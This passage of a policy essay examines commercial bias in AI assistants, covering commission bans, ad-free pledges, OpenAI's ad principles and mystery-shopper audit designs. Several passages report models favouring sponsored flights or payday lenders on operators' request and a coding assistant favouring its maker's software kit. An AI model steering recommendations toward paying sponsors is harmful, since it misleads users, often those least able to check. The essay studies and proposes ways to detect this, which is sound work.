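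Dividing responsibility this way leaves hard cases. Most models in the payday loan test suggested the lenders even though the system prompt called for this only when the user would benefit. The operator could blame the model, and the developer could blame the operator for choosing such sponsors. Under a brokerage rule, the firm that deals with the client can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software supplier, but it may be able to recover money from the supplier afterwards. Applying that approach to AI would give the user one company to complain to.

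The user is also not always the person who needs protection. When a doctor asks an assistant about a drug, the doctor is the user, but the patient takes the drug. A duty owed only to users would protect the doctor's interests, and the patient would have to rely on the doctor's separate duty to patients.

### Proving a breach

A single recommendation proves very little about intent. A human adviser who recommends the 1.2% fund may sincerely believe in it, and a model may recommend the expensive flight by mistake. If the law required proof of intent to harm the user, most cases would fail. Under fiduciary law, investigators can instead examine whether the adviser had a conflict of interest and how the adviser dealt with it.

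An investigator can also rerun an assistant's conversation without the sponsor's instruction, but only if the company has kept the system prompt and model version it used at the time. If the preference came from training, investigators would need the company's documents, as the SEC did with Schwab. The North Carolina General Assembly bill would let officials examine code, inspect development records and test a chatbot's responses, but only for licensed health chatbots. A travel or finance assistant would be subject to the duty of loyalty but not to these inspections.

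Someone also has to bring the case, but few travellers would sue over $750, and most would never discover the loss. A regulator or a group lawsuit could combine their claims. In the Mumbai example, the website earns $135 each time a traveller loses $750, so the practice would become unprofitable if the website had to compensate travellers in more than 18% of cases. Below that rate, a fine would also be needed to make it unprofitable.

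## Banning or removing the payment

A ban removes the commission, so nobody has to prove that it influenced a particular recommendation. Under a legal duty, the adviser can still receive the commission but is expected to resist its influence. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a complete ban ends the bias because both commissions are then equal, at zero.

A ban that covers only some products can make advice worse. Suppose an unsuitable sale costs the adviser $2,500, as in the earlier example, and a ban removes the commission on product A while product B still pays $1,000. The adviser will then recommend A only to clients for whom it has at least a 70% chance of being the better match. None of the four best-known bans covered everything an adviser might sell:

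| Country | What the ban covered | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Commissions on advised sales of investments and pensions, from the end of 2012 | Commissions on mortgages and life cover |
| Netherlands | Commissions on mortgages, life insurance and pensions from 2013, and on investments from 2014 | Commissions on simpler products, such as car insurance |
| Australia | Commissions on investments and pensions, from July 2013 | Commissions on most life insurance, and until 2021 those agreed before the ban |
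| India | The upfront sales charge on mutual funds, from August 2009 | Yearly commissions from fund companies, and all commissions on insurance |

### Products and fees after the bans

The British ban was part of the Retail Distribution Review, which also raised the qualifications advisers needed, as Investment Executive notes. Advisers now agree a charge with the client and can deduct it from the money the client invests. In 2014 the consultancy Europe Economics reported to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that sales had shifted from products that had paid high commissions towards those that had paid little or nothing. We would expect this if commissions had biased the advice, although index funds were also becoming more popular in countries without a ban.

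Advice remained expensive. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that advisers charged an average of 2.4% of the amount invested upfront and 0.8% a year afterwards. The investments cost another 1.1% a year. A client with £100,000 would therefore pay about £2,400 upfront and £1,900 a year.

Firms hardly competed on price. More than 80% of ongoing services charged one of three round percentages, and the FCA found no noticeable difference between services that charged 1% a year and those that charged 0.5%. Many clients did not know what they were paying and judged the advice by how well their investments had done. The ban gave advisers less reason to prefer one fund to another, but it did not make clients better at judging what advice was worth.

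Evidence from the Netherlands is thinner but encouraging. Funds Europe (2023) quotes Mairead McGuinness, then EU financial services commissioner, saying that the Dutch ban "has not led to a reduction in retail investment". But a stable total doesn't show whether small savers kept investing. The FCA found that Dutch savers were more confident about investing on their own, so a similar ban might do more harm where people depend more on advisers.

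In Australia, the FCA saw evidence that a lack of transparency could lead to high advice charges, particularly because people had few other sources of help. The number of Australian advisers later fell from about 28,000 at the start of 2019 to under 16,000 in 2023. The ban is unlikely to be the main cause, since it began more than five years before the fall. The fall coincided with tougher education requirements and followed a public inquiry into misconduct.

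India's ban shows the danger of covering one product but not its close substitutes. Before August 2009, a fund could deduct up to 2.25% of an investment to pay the distributor, or about 340 rupees on 15,140. The same sum paid into the endowment policy in Anagol and colleagues' study could earn the agent about 5,300 rupees. The ban widened that gap. Investors who would have bought a fund anyway saved the charge, but savers who relied on an agent may have heard even less about funds.

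### Do people with little money lose access to advice?

The main objection to a ban is that people with modest savings cannot or will not pay for advice directly. British figures give this some support. Firms told the FCA that it cost around £1,000 just to take on a new client and learn about their finances. An adviser who charges 2.4% would receive £240 from a client who invests £10,000, and would recover the £1,000 only from someone who invests about £42,000 or more.

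The average British client had more than £150,000 under advice. One client with £250,000 brings in as much revenue as ten with £25,000 each and takes a tenth of the preparation. Many firms had considered offering simpler, one-off advice but decided it would be unprofitable.

The FCA estimated that 8.4 million adults with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal support with investment decisions in the previous year. Of all adults with that much to invest, 37% held it entirely in cash. In the FCA's illustration, £10,000 in cash in 2008 would have grown to £11,720 by 2018, compared with £21,905 if invested. If the second figure leaves out charges, average British fees would have reduced it to about £17,900. Someone who would otherwise have stayed in cash would have been better off even with expensive advice, at least in a decade when markets did well.

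But these figures describe Britain seven years after the ban, so they don't measure what the ban changed. The most common reason for not seeking advice, given by 67% of consumers, was that they didn't think they needed it. The number of adults who received advice rose from 3.1 million in 2017 to 4.1 million in 2020, which is evidence against a continuing decline but doesn't show how many people lost their adviser in 2013. Investment Executive reports that adviser numbers rose by about 4% from 35,000 in 2012, but this comparison misses anyone who had already left the profession because the ban was coming.

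Commissions don't remove the cost of serving small clients either. A 3% commission on £10,000 is £300, also far below £1,000. An adviser who relies on commissions can serve that client only by spending less time, covering the loss with income from richer clients, or choosing a product that pays a higher commission. Commissions do let clients avoid a visible fee, which may matter to someone who would never pay £500 to hear that no change is necessary.

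A good default investment can also replace some advice, as Chalmers and Reuter found in Oregon. Britain began enrolling workers in pensions automatically in October 2012, just before the ban. This probably protected many people who had no adviser, but makes the ban's effect harder to isolate.

Automated investment services might have served people whom advisers turned away, but only 1.3% of British adults had used one in the past year. According to the FCA, the most likely users were confident people who could have afforded a human adviser. Others wanted to speak to a person or distrusted unfamiliar brands. General AI assistants have reached far more people than these services, so they may fill the gap. If they do, commercial bias in their answers would most harm people who cannot afford a second opinion.

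### Why the European Union has no general ban

Since 2018, EU law has barred investment advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commissions. Other advisers can accept them under certain conditions. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2023) concluded that commissions lead to the sale of more expensive products. It noted that retail clients paid about 40% more than institutional investors in 2021, although some of that difference reflects the higher cost of handling small accounts.

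The cheapest index funds pay no inducements, which puts them at a disadvantage with advisers, as ECMI's *The Retail Investment Strategy* points out.

McGuinness had nevertheless abandoned a full ban in April 2023, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission drops ban on broker inducements*. The Commission instead proposed to ban inducements only on sales without advice, according to Funds Europe. In June 2024 the Council, which represents the member states, removed this narrower ban too, according to the European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*.

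Negotiators agreed on a compromise in December 2025. Firms would have had to show that an inducement brought the client a "tangible benefit" and state its cost separately from other charges, according to the law firm CMS. Countries could still have introduced their own bans.

On 12 November 2026 the European Parliament unexpectedly rejected the compromise by 300 votes to 286. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* reports that some opponents wanted stronger protection while others objected to more bureaucracy. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat, complained that the compromise did not ban commissions. Markus Ferber, a German conservative, said the rules would have added another layer of regulation without bringing more people into the markets. EFAMA, the fund industry's association, had asked members of the Parliament to vote no in its *Open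 letter to MEPs on RIS*.

According to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), Parliament did adopt a separate regulation on the documents that describe investment products, and the rejected directive is now with the Council. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter that strongly favours curbs on commissions, reported on 4 December that a paper meant to revive the directive would drop the test of whether inducements benefit clients and an annual statement of what the commissions had cost them.

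### How incentives survive a ban

A firm that sells its own products can profit from biased advice without paying anyone a commission, as the Dutch banks could with car loans. The FCA found that British clients' investment portfolios cost between 0.4% and 2.0% a year. If a firm puts a client's £100,000 into its own fund at 2.0% instead of another company's at 0.4%, it collects £2,000 a year that it would not otherwise receive. It can pass this incentive on to its staff through sales targets and bonuses.

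Payments can also return under another name. In 2013 the FCA criticised insurers' payments to British advisory firms for services such as training and technology, because the payments could influence which products the firms recommended. A regulator can forbid such payments too, but it first has to work out whether they are really for the services named in the contract.

Even a fee from the client can bias advice. At average British charges, an adviser earns £1,200 immediately and £400 a year if a client invests £50,000, but nothing if the client uses the money to repay a mortgage. The conflict is especially serious when a client is deciding whether to transfer out of a guaranteed, salary-linked pension. In October 2020 the FCA banned most advice charges that depended on the client transferring.

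Ongoing fees also tempt firms to charge for advice that clients don't need or don't receive. British firms that offered both one-off and ongoing advice placed more than 90% of new clients in the ongoing service, and the FCA worried that some clients were paying for help they didn't need. In Australia, the public inquiry found that large firms had charged clients for advice they never received.

### Assistants that refuse advertising

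No country has banned payments for AI recommendations in the way these four banned commissions, but a company can refuse the money, as Anthropic committed to do on 4 February 2026. It promoted the decision with a Super Bowl commercial in which an AI therapist recommends a dating app, according to Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026). The commitment also served as marketing against OpenAI.

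Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers, and placements of other companies' products that users did not ask for. The company says it earns its revenue from subscriptions and business contracts.

Anthropic's main argument is that ads change an assistant's incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can explore the causes, while one with ads may also treat the conversation as a chance to sell something. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward longer and more frequent conversations, and that companies tend to expand advertising once they depend on its revenue. ChatGPT's ads have expanded quickly, though this doesn't show that they have affected its answers.

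The commitment is weaker than a legal ban because Anthropic can withdraw it, and the company promises only to explain why if it does. A broken promise would at least be public, and in the United States a company that advertised an ad-free assistant while secretly taking payments could face a deception case.

The post also says that Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish if the user initiates them. It does not say whether a merchant could pay Anthropic a fee on the sale. That condition would not settle the matter, since the traveller to Mumbai also asked for a flight.

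Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, began showing ads in 2024, started phasing them out in late 2025, and had halted them by February 2026 over concerns about trust, according to TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Perplexity just removed ads to protect trust* quotes an executive who worried that "a user would just start doubting everything". It also says the company has no plans to bring ads back, so the halt may not be temporary.

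Trust was probably not the only reason Perplexity gave up advertising. Ads were a small and disappointing source of revenue, which made them easier to give up. EMARKETER reports that Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025 while struggling to make money from AI search, and that subscriptions brought in most of its revenue. A year earlier its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, had expected advertising to become the main source of income "if we crack it", according to The Deep View's *Perplexity shuns ads for enterprises, devices*. With about 60 million users, Perplexity was also much less attractive to advertisers than ChatGPT.

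The concern about trust still has some basis. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos survey in which 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less. But people may react differently from what they say in a survey when they haven't recognised the ads, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

### Which incentives remain under a subscription

A subscription gives the company a reason to keep the customer, usually by being useful. But customers may also renew because the assistant caters to their mistakes or because they have come to depend on it.

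A flat fee also gives the company a reason to provide less help. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each answer costs the company 2 cents. Someone who asks for 100 answers leaves the company with $18, while someone who asks for 1,500 costs it $10 more than the fee. The company profits most from people who keep paying but ask little, and it could save money by answering heavy users' questions with a cheaper model.

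Charging for usage reverses this incentive. According to Sacra's *Perplexity Targets Prosumer Work Against Claude*, Perplexity added credits for its Computer agent on top of its more expensive subscriptions after dropping ads. A company that charges by the amount of work earns more when its agent does more than the task requires. A user who receives a finished report cannot easily tell whether it needed 300 credits or 100. Someone planning a single holiday can't compare suppliers the way a business running thousands of similar tasks can.

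A subscription also does not stop a company from favouring its own products. Anthropic's commitment mentions only other companies' product placements. In the coding tests described earlier, Claude Code carried no ads but still favoured Anthropic's software kit.

Operators may also have their own sponsors. Qiu and Mei list Claude as ad-free but note that this classification covers the consumer product, not the underlying model. A booking website can build its assistant on the same model and take commissions from airlines. In the flight test, Claude 4.5 Opus sometimes followed such a website's request to favour sponsors. Anthropic earns money from operators that use its models, so it has a commercial reason to make models that follow operators' instructions. It doesn't say in its post whether operators may accept payment for recommendations.

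### The case for advertising

Advertising can pay for access for people who would not or could not subscribe. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, that its free and low-cost plans require significant infrastructure, and that ads can help support them. Commission bans raise the same concern about access, but an adviser spends around £1,000 on a new client before giving any advice, while an assistant can answer one more question for very little.

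Independent research suggests that people can value free digital services highly. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) used online surveys to estimate that the median user would need to be paid about $17,500 a year to give up search engines. The choices were hypothetical, and they measured the value of having any search engine at all, not of having one with ads. Still, if an assistant is worth a small fraction of that, losing it would harm most people more than seeing a labelled ad for meal kits.

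It is less clear that free access depends on advertising. Investors and subscribers funded free access to ChatGPT for more than three years before it carried ads. Anthropic also offers a free version of its assistant without ads, uses smaller models to help keep it up to date, and may introduce cheaper subscriptions. But Anthropic has to pay for the free version with revenue from other customers, which becomes harder as the number of free users grows.

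ChatGPT's advertising revenue would not pay for much either. By late August it was at most about a dollar per user per year, which would cover 50 answers at the invented cost of 2 cents each. Revenue per user may grow, but so may the cost of serving people who use the assistant for longer tasks.

The case for advertising supports ads outside the answer, not selling the recommendation. The traveller to Mumbai loses $750, enough to pay for more than three years of a $20 monthly subscription, and the website receives only a small part of it.

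## Keeping ads apart from answers, and checking the separation

OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers depends partly on how the company built its software and partly on decisions that outsiders cannot see.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published on 16 January, sets out five principles:

- **Mission alignment:** Advertising supports OpenAI's mission and makes AI more accessible.
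- **Answer independence:** Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. Ads are always separate and clearly labelled.
- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- **Choice and control:** Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads. There will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid subscription.
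- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI's five principles do not include the exclusions of under-18s and of "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics", which it announced only as conditions of its test. These conditions have proved easier to change than the principles. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March.

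According to *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in October that it was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT is still processing a request. Such an ad can be separate, labelled and have no effect on the answer, but the user may see the advertiser's offer before the advice.

OpenAI's limits on data restrict what advertisers can learn from it more than what they can give it. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) describes a test in which the news site 404 Media bought ads in ChatGPT. Advertisers could upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, and OpenAI would match them to its users. OpenAI told 404 Media that an advertiser can target a list only if it matches at least 25,000 users, that advertisers can't see who matched, and that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours. According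 to OpenAI's help page, advertisers can also add tracking tags to their links, so a shop can tell which visitors clicked on a ChatGPT ad.

None of this requires OpenAI to reveal a conversation. Other chatbot companies may be less careful. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that 15 of 20 popular chatbots shared the web addresses of conversations or other chat identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media services.

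OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and forbids steering users through selective emphasis or omission. The 2025 editions added that a model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. A model that praised a hotel because the hotel had paid OpenAI would break both rules. However, models don't always follow the Spec. It also lets operators give their own instructions, and GPT-5.1 recommended the sponsored flight half the time when a booking website asked it to favour sponsors.

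### What the software separates

EconoTimes notes that when the ad system's models and code are separate from those that produce the answers, a delay or outage in the ad system doesn't hold up the answer. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to keep the systems apart even if it didn't care about independent advice.

This protects the answer from the bids made on that conversation, but it does not secure the rest of what OpenAI has promised:

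| Promise | What it depends on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bids do not affect the answer | Separate models and code | OpenAI connects the two systems |
| Ads are labelled and separate | The design of the page | A new format makes the label easier to miss |
| Ads stay away from sensitive topics | Software that classifies conversations, and OpenAI's list of topics | The software misjudges a conversation, or OpenAI shortens the list |
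| Under-18s see no ads | The age a user gives, and a prediction | The user lies and the prediction is wrong |
| Advertisers do not see conversations | Reports that contain only totals | OpenAI starts to offer more detailed reports |
| OpenAI optimises answers for helpfulness | Decisions about training | Revenue influences those decisions |

The last promise is the hardest to check. Suppose OpenAI has two candidate versions of its next model, and users rate them equally helpful. One tends to end its answers by suggesting things to buy, and conversations with it bring in 3% more advertising revenue. If OpenAI releases that version for the extra revenue, advertising has changed the answers, even though the model received no bids and no one used revenue as a training reward. Ten such choices in a row would raise revenue per conversation by about 34%, though no single one would look like a decision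 to sell recommendations.

dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, a post for the Canadian internet policy clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers become a second customer with "the real money", so that the developer stops optimising the tool for its users. This is too strong for ChatGPT at present, because subscriptions also bring in money and ads earn OpenAI at most about a dollar per user per year. But the incentive grows with the revenue.

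Ads could also influence answers through conversations about the ads themselves. In January OpenAI suggested that users might soon be able to ask questions about an ad before buying. The model would need information about the ad to answer them. If the user then returns to the original question, the advertiser's claims may still be in the conversation, and OpenAI would have to stop the model from relying on them.

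Other large companies also keep ads visibly separate from answers. Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answer and introduces them in what it calls an "ad voice". Google can place ads above, below and, in some countries, within its AI Overviews. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system that auctioned places inside the generated text.

### Stock analysts and investment bankers

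Investment banks faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Their analysts publicly rated companies' shares as ones to buy or sell, while the banks earned large fees from the same companies for issuing shares and arranging mergers. A poor rating could lose the bank a client, and analysts' pay often depended partly on the banking business they helped to win. In emails that New York's attorney general released in 2002, analysts at Merrill Lynch privately disparaged shares that they recommended in public.

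In April 2003 ten large banks agreed with US regulators to pay about $1.4 billion, in what became known as the Global Research Analyst Settlement. About $430 million of this was to buy independent research for the banks' customers. The banks also had to change how they worked:

- Research and investment banking became separate departments with separate reporting lines.
- Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay or decide which companies they covered.
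- Research budgets could not depend on banking revenue.
- Analysts could not join bankers in pitching for business.
- Conversations between the two departments generally needed a compliance officer present.

Barber, Lehavy, McNichols and Trueman (2006) found that the share of "buy" ratings fell from 74% in mid-2000 to 42% in June 2003, while "sell" ratings rose from 2% to 17%. The settlement can't have caused most of this change, because the banks signed it only two months before that period ended. Share prices had collapsed, and rules introduced in 2002 had already required firms to publish how many of their ratings were buys, holds and sells.

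A better test compares analysts whose bank did business with the company they rated to analysts whose bank did not. Kadan, Madureira, Wang and Zach (2009) found that after the reforms, analysts with such a tie were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Recommendations also became less informative overall, partly because many banks switched from a five-grade scale to a three-grade one.

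Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) compared banks that had signed the settlement with banks that had not. The bias towards clients fell substantially at the banks that signed but persisted at the others, even though the general rules on analysts had been tightened for everyone around the same time. The banks that signed had paid heavily, accepted stricter terms and come under closer scrutiny, so the study can't show which of these mattered most. But it is evidence that a general rule to keep research independent achieves little without stronger measures to back it up.

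Even the stronger separation weakened over time. In 2014 the US brokerage regulator FINRA fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million for letting their analysts help compete for a role in a planned share sale by the retailer Toys "R" Us. Several of those firms had signed the 2003 settlement.

OpenAI's separate code resembles the rule that put analysts and bankers in separate departments. The settlement also cut the link between banking revenue and analysts' pay. An equivalent rule for OpenAI, which its five principles don't include, would bar the people who train and select ChatGPT's models from having advertising revenue targets or access to advertising results.

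Unlike a stock analyst, an AI model has no bonus to earn, but its recommendations are harder to check for bias. Analysts' ratings were public and dated, so economists could compare thousands of them with the banks' client lists. ChatGPT's recommendations are private, so researchers have to query it themselves to get a sample.

### What outsiders have measured

Researchers have begun to do this with sock puppet audits. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) explains that in these audits, software simulates users who behave like real ones, and researchers record what the system shows them.

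The most detailed audit of ChatGPT's ads so far is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, published in August 2026. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa also discussed who sees the ads in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an October 2026 article for the Brookings Institution. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* gives the audit's main results. The researchers created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. Using 335 prompts, they held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about three ads per 100 conversations.

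Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing an ad were multiplied by 0.98. That sounds small, but over a difference of $50,000 it compounds to

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the odds fall by almost two-thirds. If the account with the lower income saw an ad in 4% of conversations, the other would see one in about 1.5%. The published 0.98 is rounded, and the true reduction over $50,000 could be anywhere from about a half to nearly three-quarters on that account alone.

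The study doesn't show why this happened. Advertisers may have targeted lower-income users, or the simulated users may have discussed different topics. The team found no significant relationship between race and ads, but cautioned that the sample was too small to be conclusive.

Retail and information companies placed about 57% of the ads, which mostly promoted the advertiser rather than a particular product. The ads were clearly separated from the answers in the layout, as OpenAI had promised, but the results that Communicate Online reports include no test of whether the recommendations changed.

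Companies that sell marketing tools have run larger but less careful counts. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* covers more than 401,000 prompts between 21 May and 8 June. In WIRED's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions*, a journalist saw an ad after about one in five questions that opened a new conversation. These rates differ mainly because the questions differed, so they don't show a trend.

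*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) comes closest to examining the answers. Deda's employer, SE Ranking, ran 50,006 prompts with a commercial purpose on 23 July 2026 and saved both the answer and any ad. Ads appeared for 26% of the prompts, always below the answer. When an ad appeared, the answer named the advertiser 4.4% of the time and cited the advertiser's website 3.6% of the time.

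Even if advertising caused every one of those mentions, it put the advertiser's name into fewer than one in 20 of the answers that carried its ad. But these low figures don't show that advertising caused none of the mentions. If ChatGPT would have named the same companies in 4.4% of answers anyway, advertising added no mentions, and if it would have named them in 2%, advertising more than doubled their mentions. SE Ranking couldn't estimate that rate because it had no accounts without ads to compare. Its count would also miss an answer that never named the advertiser but discouraged the user from buying a competitor's product.

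The audit also bears on OpenAI's promise about topics. Ads appeared on 29% of healthcare prompts and 29% of prompts about news and politics, compared with 3% and 7% in Google's AI Mode. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rules, because all the prompts had a commercial purpose and many of the news and politics prompts were about newspaper subscriptions, which OpenAI may reasonably not consider political. But it does show that the promise's effect depends heavily on how OpenAI defines those topics, which was also one of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' objections to the policy.

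About one ad in seven was no more relevant to the prompt than an ad chosen at random. BestMoney, a website that compares financial and other products, placed at least 13.6% of the ads. Comparison sites commonly earn commissions from the companies they list, so one click on a properly labelled ad can take a user from an independent answer to conflicted advice.

Advertisers can't do much to help check the separation because, according to Deda, they don't see which questions or conversations triggered their ads. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents advertisers from comparing their spending with what ChatGPT said about them in the same conversations.

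### A mystery-shopper test for an assistant

No published audit has compared the recommendations of matching ChatGPT accounts with and without ads. Such a test could borrow most of its design from the audits of financial advisers:

1. **Choose questions with a known best answer.** Two funds may track the same index at different fees, or a company may charge for filling out a form that the government provides free. The researchers write down the right answer before they begin. They also run a pilot to make sure that sellers of the worse option are advertising on the topic.
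2. **Create the accounts in pairs.** Both accounts use the free version of ChatGPT with the same settings, and a coin toss decides which of them has ads turned off. Comparing a free account with a paid one would be simpler, but the paid one may use a better model. Turning off ads reduces the number of free messages, so both accounts have to stay within the lower limit.
3. **Vary the profiles between pairs but not within them.** Some pairs can mention a tight budget and others a comfortable one. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of ads on TikTok, used the price of the user's phone to represent income.
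4. **Ask both accounts at the same time.** Each question goes into a new conversation, word for word the same, and the researchers repeat it on several days.
5. **Add a second ad-free account to some pairs.** ChatGPT's answers vary by chance, and two identical accounts show by how much. Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, used identical control accounts in this way to allow for chance, and attributed differences in 11.7% of Google's results to personalisation.
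6. **Hide the ads from the people who score the answers.** Someone else removes every ad and label and shuffles the answers. The scorers then record which option each answer recommends, whether it mentions the better one, and what it says about the price.
7. **Compare all the answers from each group.** It is tempting to look only at conversations in which an ad appeared. But those conversations were about topics that attracted advertisers, so they would differ from the rest even if the ads had no effect.

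The scoring first needs to be tested on answers people have already classified by hand, because *Just Ask for a Table* showed how much small software errors can distort the results.

### How many conversations it would take

Suppose that, without ads, the assistant recommends the worse option 20% of the time. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

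Here p₁ is the rate without ads and p₂ the rate with them. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a rise from 20% to 25%, this gives

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

| Rate with ads | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 40 |
| 30% | 290 |
| 25% | 1,090 |
| 21% | 25,600 |

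The formula gives 36 for the largest difference, but its results are slightly too low for small samples, so 40 is safer. An afternoon of testing would therefore be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. It would be much harder to distinguish an honest company whose ads slightly influence its answers from one whose ads have no effect on them.

The smaller effects are also more realistic to look for, because ads appeared on only about a quarter of SE Ranking's commercial prompts. If an ad raised the rate of bad recommendations by 20 percentage points, but only in the conversations where it appeared, the average over all conversations would rise by about 5 points. Choosing topics with more ads would make the overall effect larger and easier to detect.

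The calculation assumes that conversations are independent, but those held on the same account share a profile and may share an experiment that OpenAI has placed the account in. If each account asks 40 questions and the correlation between its answers is 0.02, the researchers need 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78 times as many conversations, or about 1,940 in each group. That means 49 accounts with ads and 49 without. *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* used 91 accounts and far more conversations, so a test of this size is feasible.

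If the researchers found a rate of 20% in both groups, with 1,090 conversations in each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. They could say that ads did not raise the rate by 5 points, but not that ads had no effect. Even a 1-point increase would mean a great many bad recommendations among a billion users.

### What the test would miss

New accounts have no conversation history. With a real user, ChatGPT can draw on months of earlier conversations, and the ad system can use them too if the user allows it. Invented email addresses also won't appear on any advertiser's uploaded list. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) lists unrepresentative samples and limited observation among the general weaknesses of outside audits. Volunteers could fill part of the gap by tossing a coin each week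 to decide whether to turn off ads in their own accounts, then submitting ChatGPT's answers to a fixed set of questions. Auditors could then compare the answers each volunteer received with ads on and with ads off.

Researchers would also have to repeat the test after every major model update and keep some questions secret so that no one could train a model to pass.

The most serious gap in the paired test is that it can't detect bias that both groups share. If OpenAI had trained its model on advertising revenue, or had picked the version that sold more, accounts with and without ads would get the same slanted advice from the same model. The test would find no difference, even though advertising had influenced the answers indirectly, in a way that separate code can't prevent.

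Researchers could look for shared bias by comparing how often ChatGPT recommends companies before and after they start advertising in it, as more than 100,000 businesses have done. If recommendations rose in the months after companies began to advertise, but didn't change for similar companies that did not advertise, that would be suspicious. It wouldn't be proof, because a company often begins advertising when it has a new product that deserves more recommendations. This method would also miss a general tendency to suggest buying something, which benefits all advertisers at once.

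### What access to the company's records would add

OpenAI already has some of the evidence that outsiders lack. In March 2026 it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. But users in Tang and colleagues' experiment rated answers with hidden ads as more credible than answers without, so trust is weak evidence that answers are independent of ads. OpenAI could instead keep a random group of users free of ads, as companies often do when they test a feature, and let outside researchers compare the recommendations in the two groups. The comparison would cover users' real histories and enough conversations to detect a 1-point effect, though the researchers would need strict privacy rules.

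Qiu and Mei distinguish between estimating how much a commercial intervention changes an answer and identifying where in the system it happened. A mystery-shopper test can do the first, but the second usually requires the company's records:

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Logs of what the answering model received | Whether bids, ads or advertisers' names ever reached it |
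| System prompts, with dates | Whether an instruction favoured advertisers, and how answers change without it |
| Rankings of web pages and products | Whether payment moved a product before the model saw the list |
| Training rewards and data | Whether clicks, purchases or revenue counted towards a better score |
| Reasons for releasing one version over another | Whether advertising revenue affected the choice |

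Training records might not settle whether advertising influenced the answers. A developer may reward a model when users come back after its answers, and users who come back also see more ads. Nothing in the reward would refer to advertising, and OpenAI could truthfully describe it as a measure of helpfulness. An auditor could test the reward's effect by training two small models, one with the reward and one without, and asking both the mystery shopper's questions. Only the developer, or an auditor with similar access and computing power, could run that experiment.
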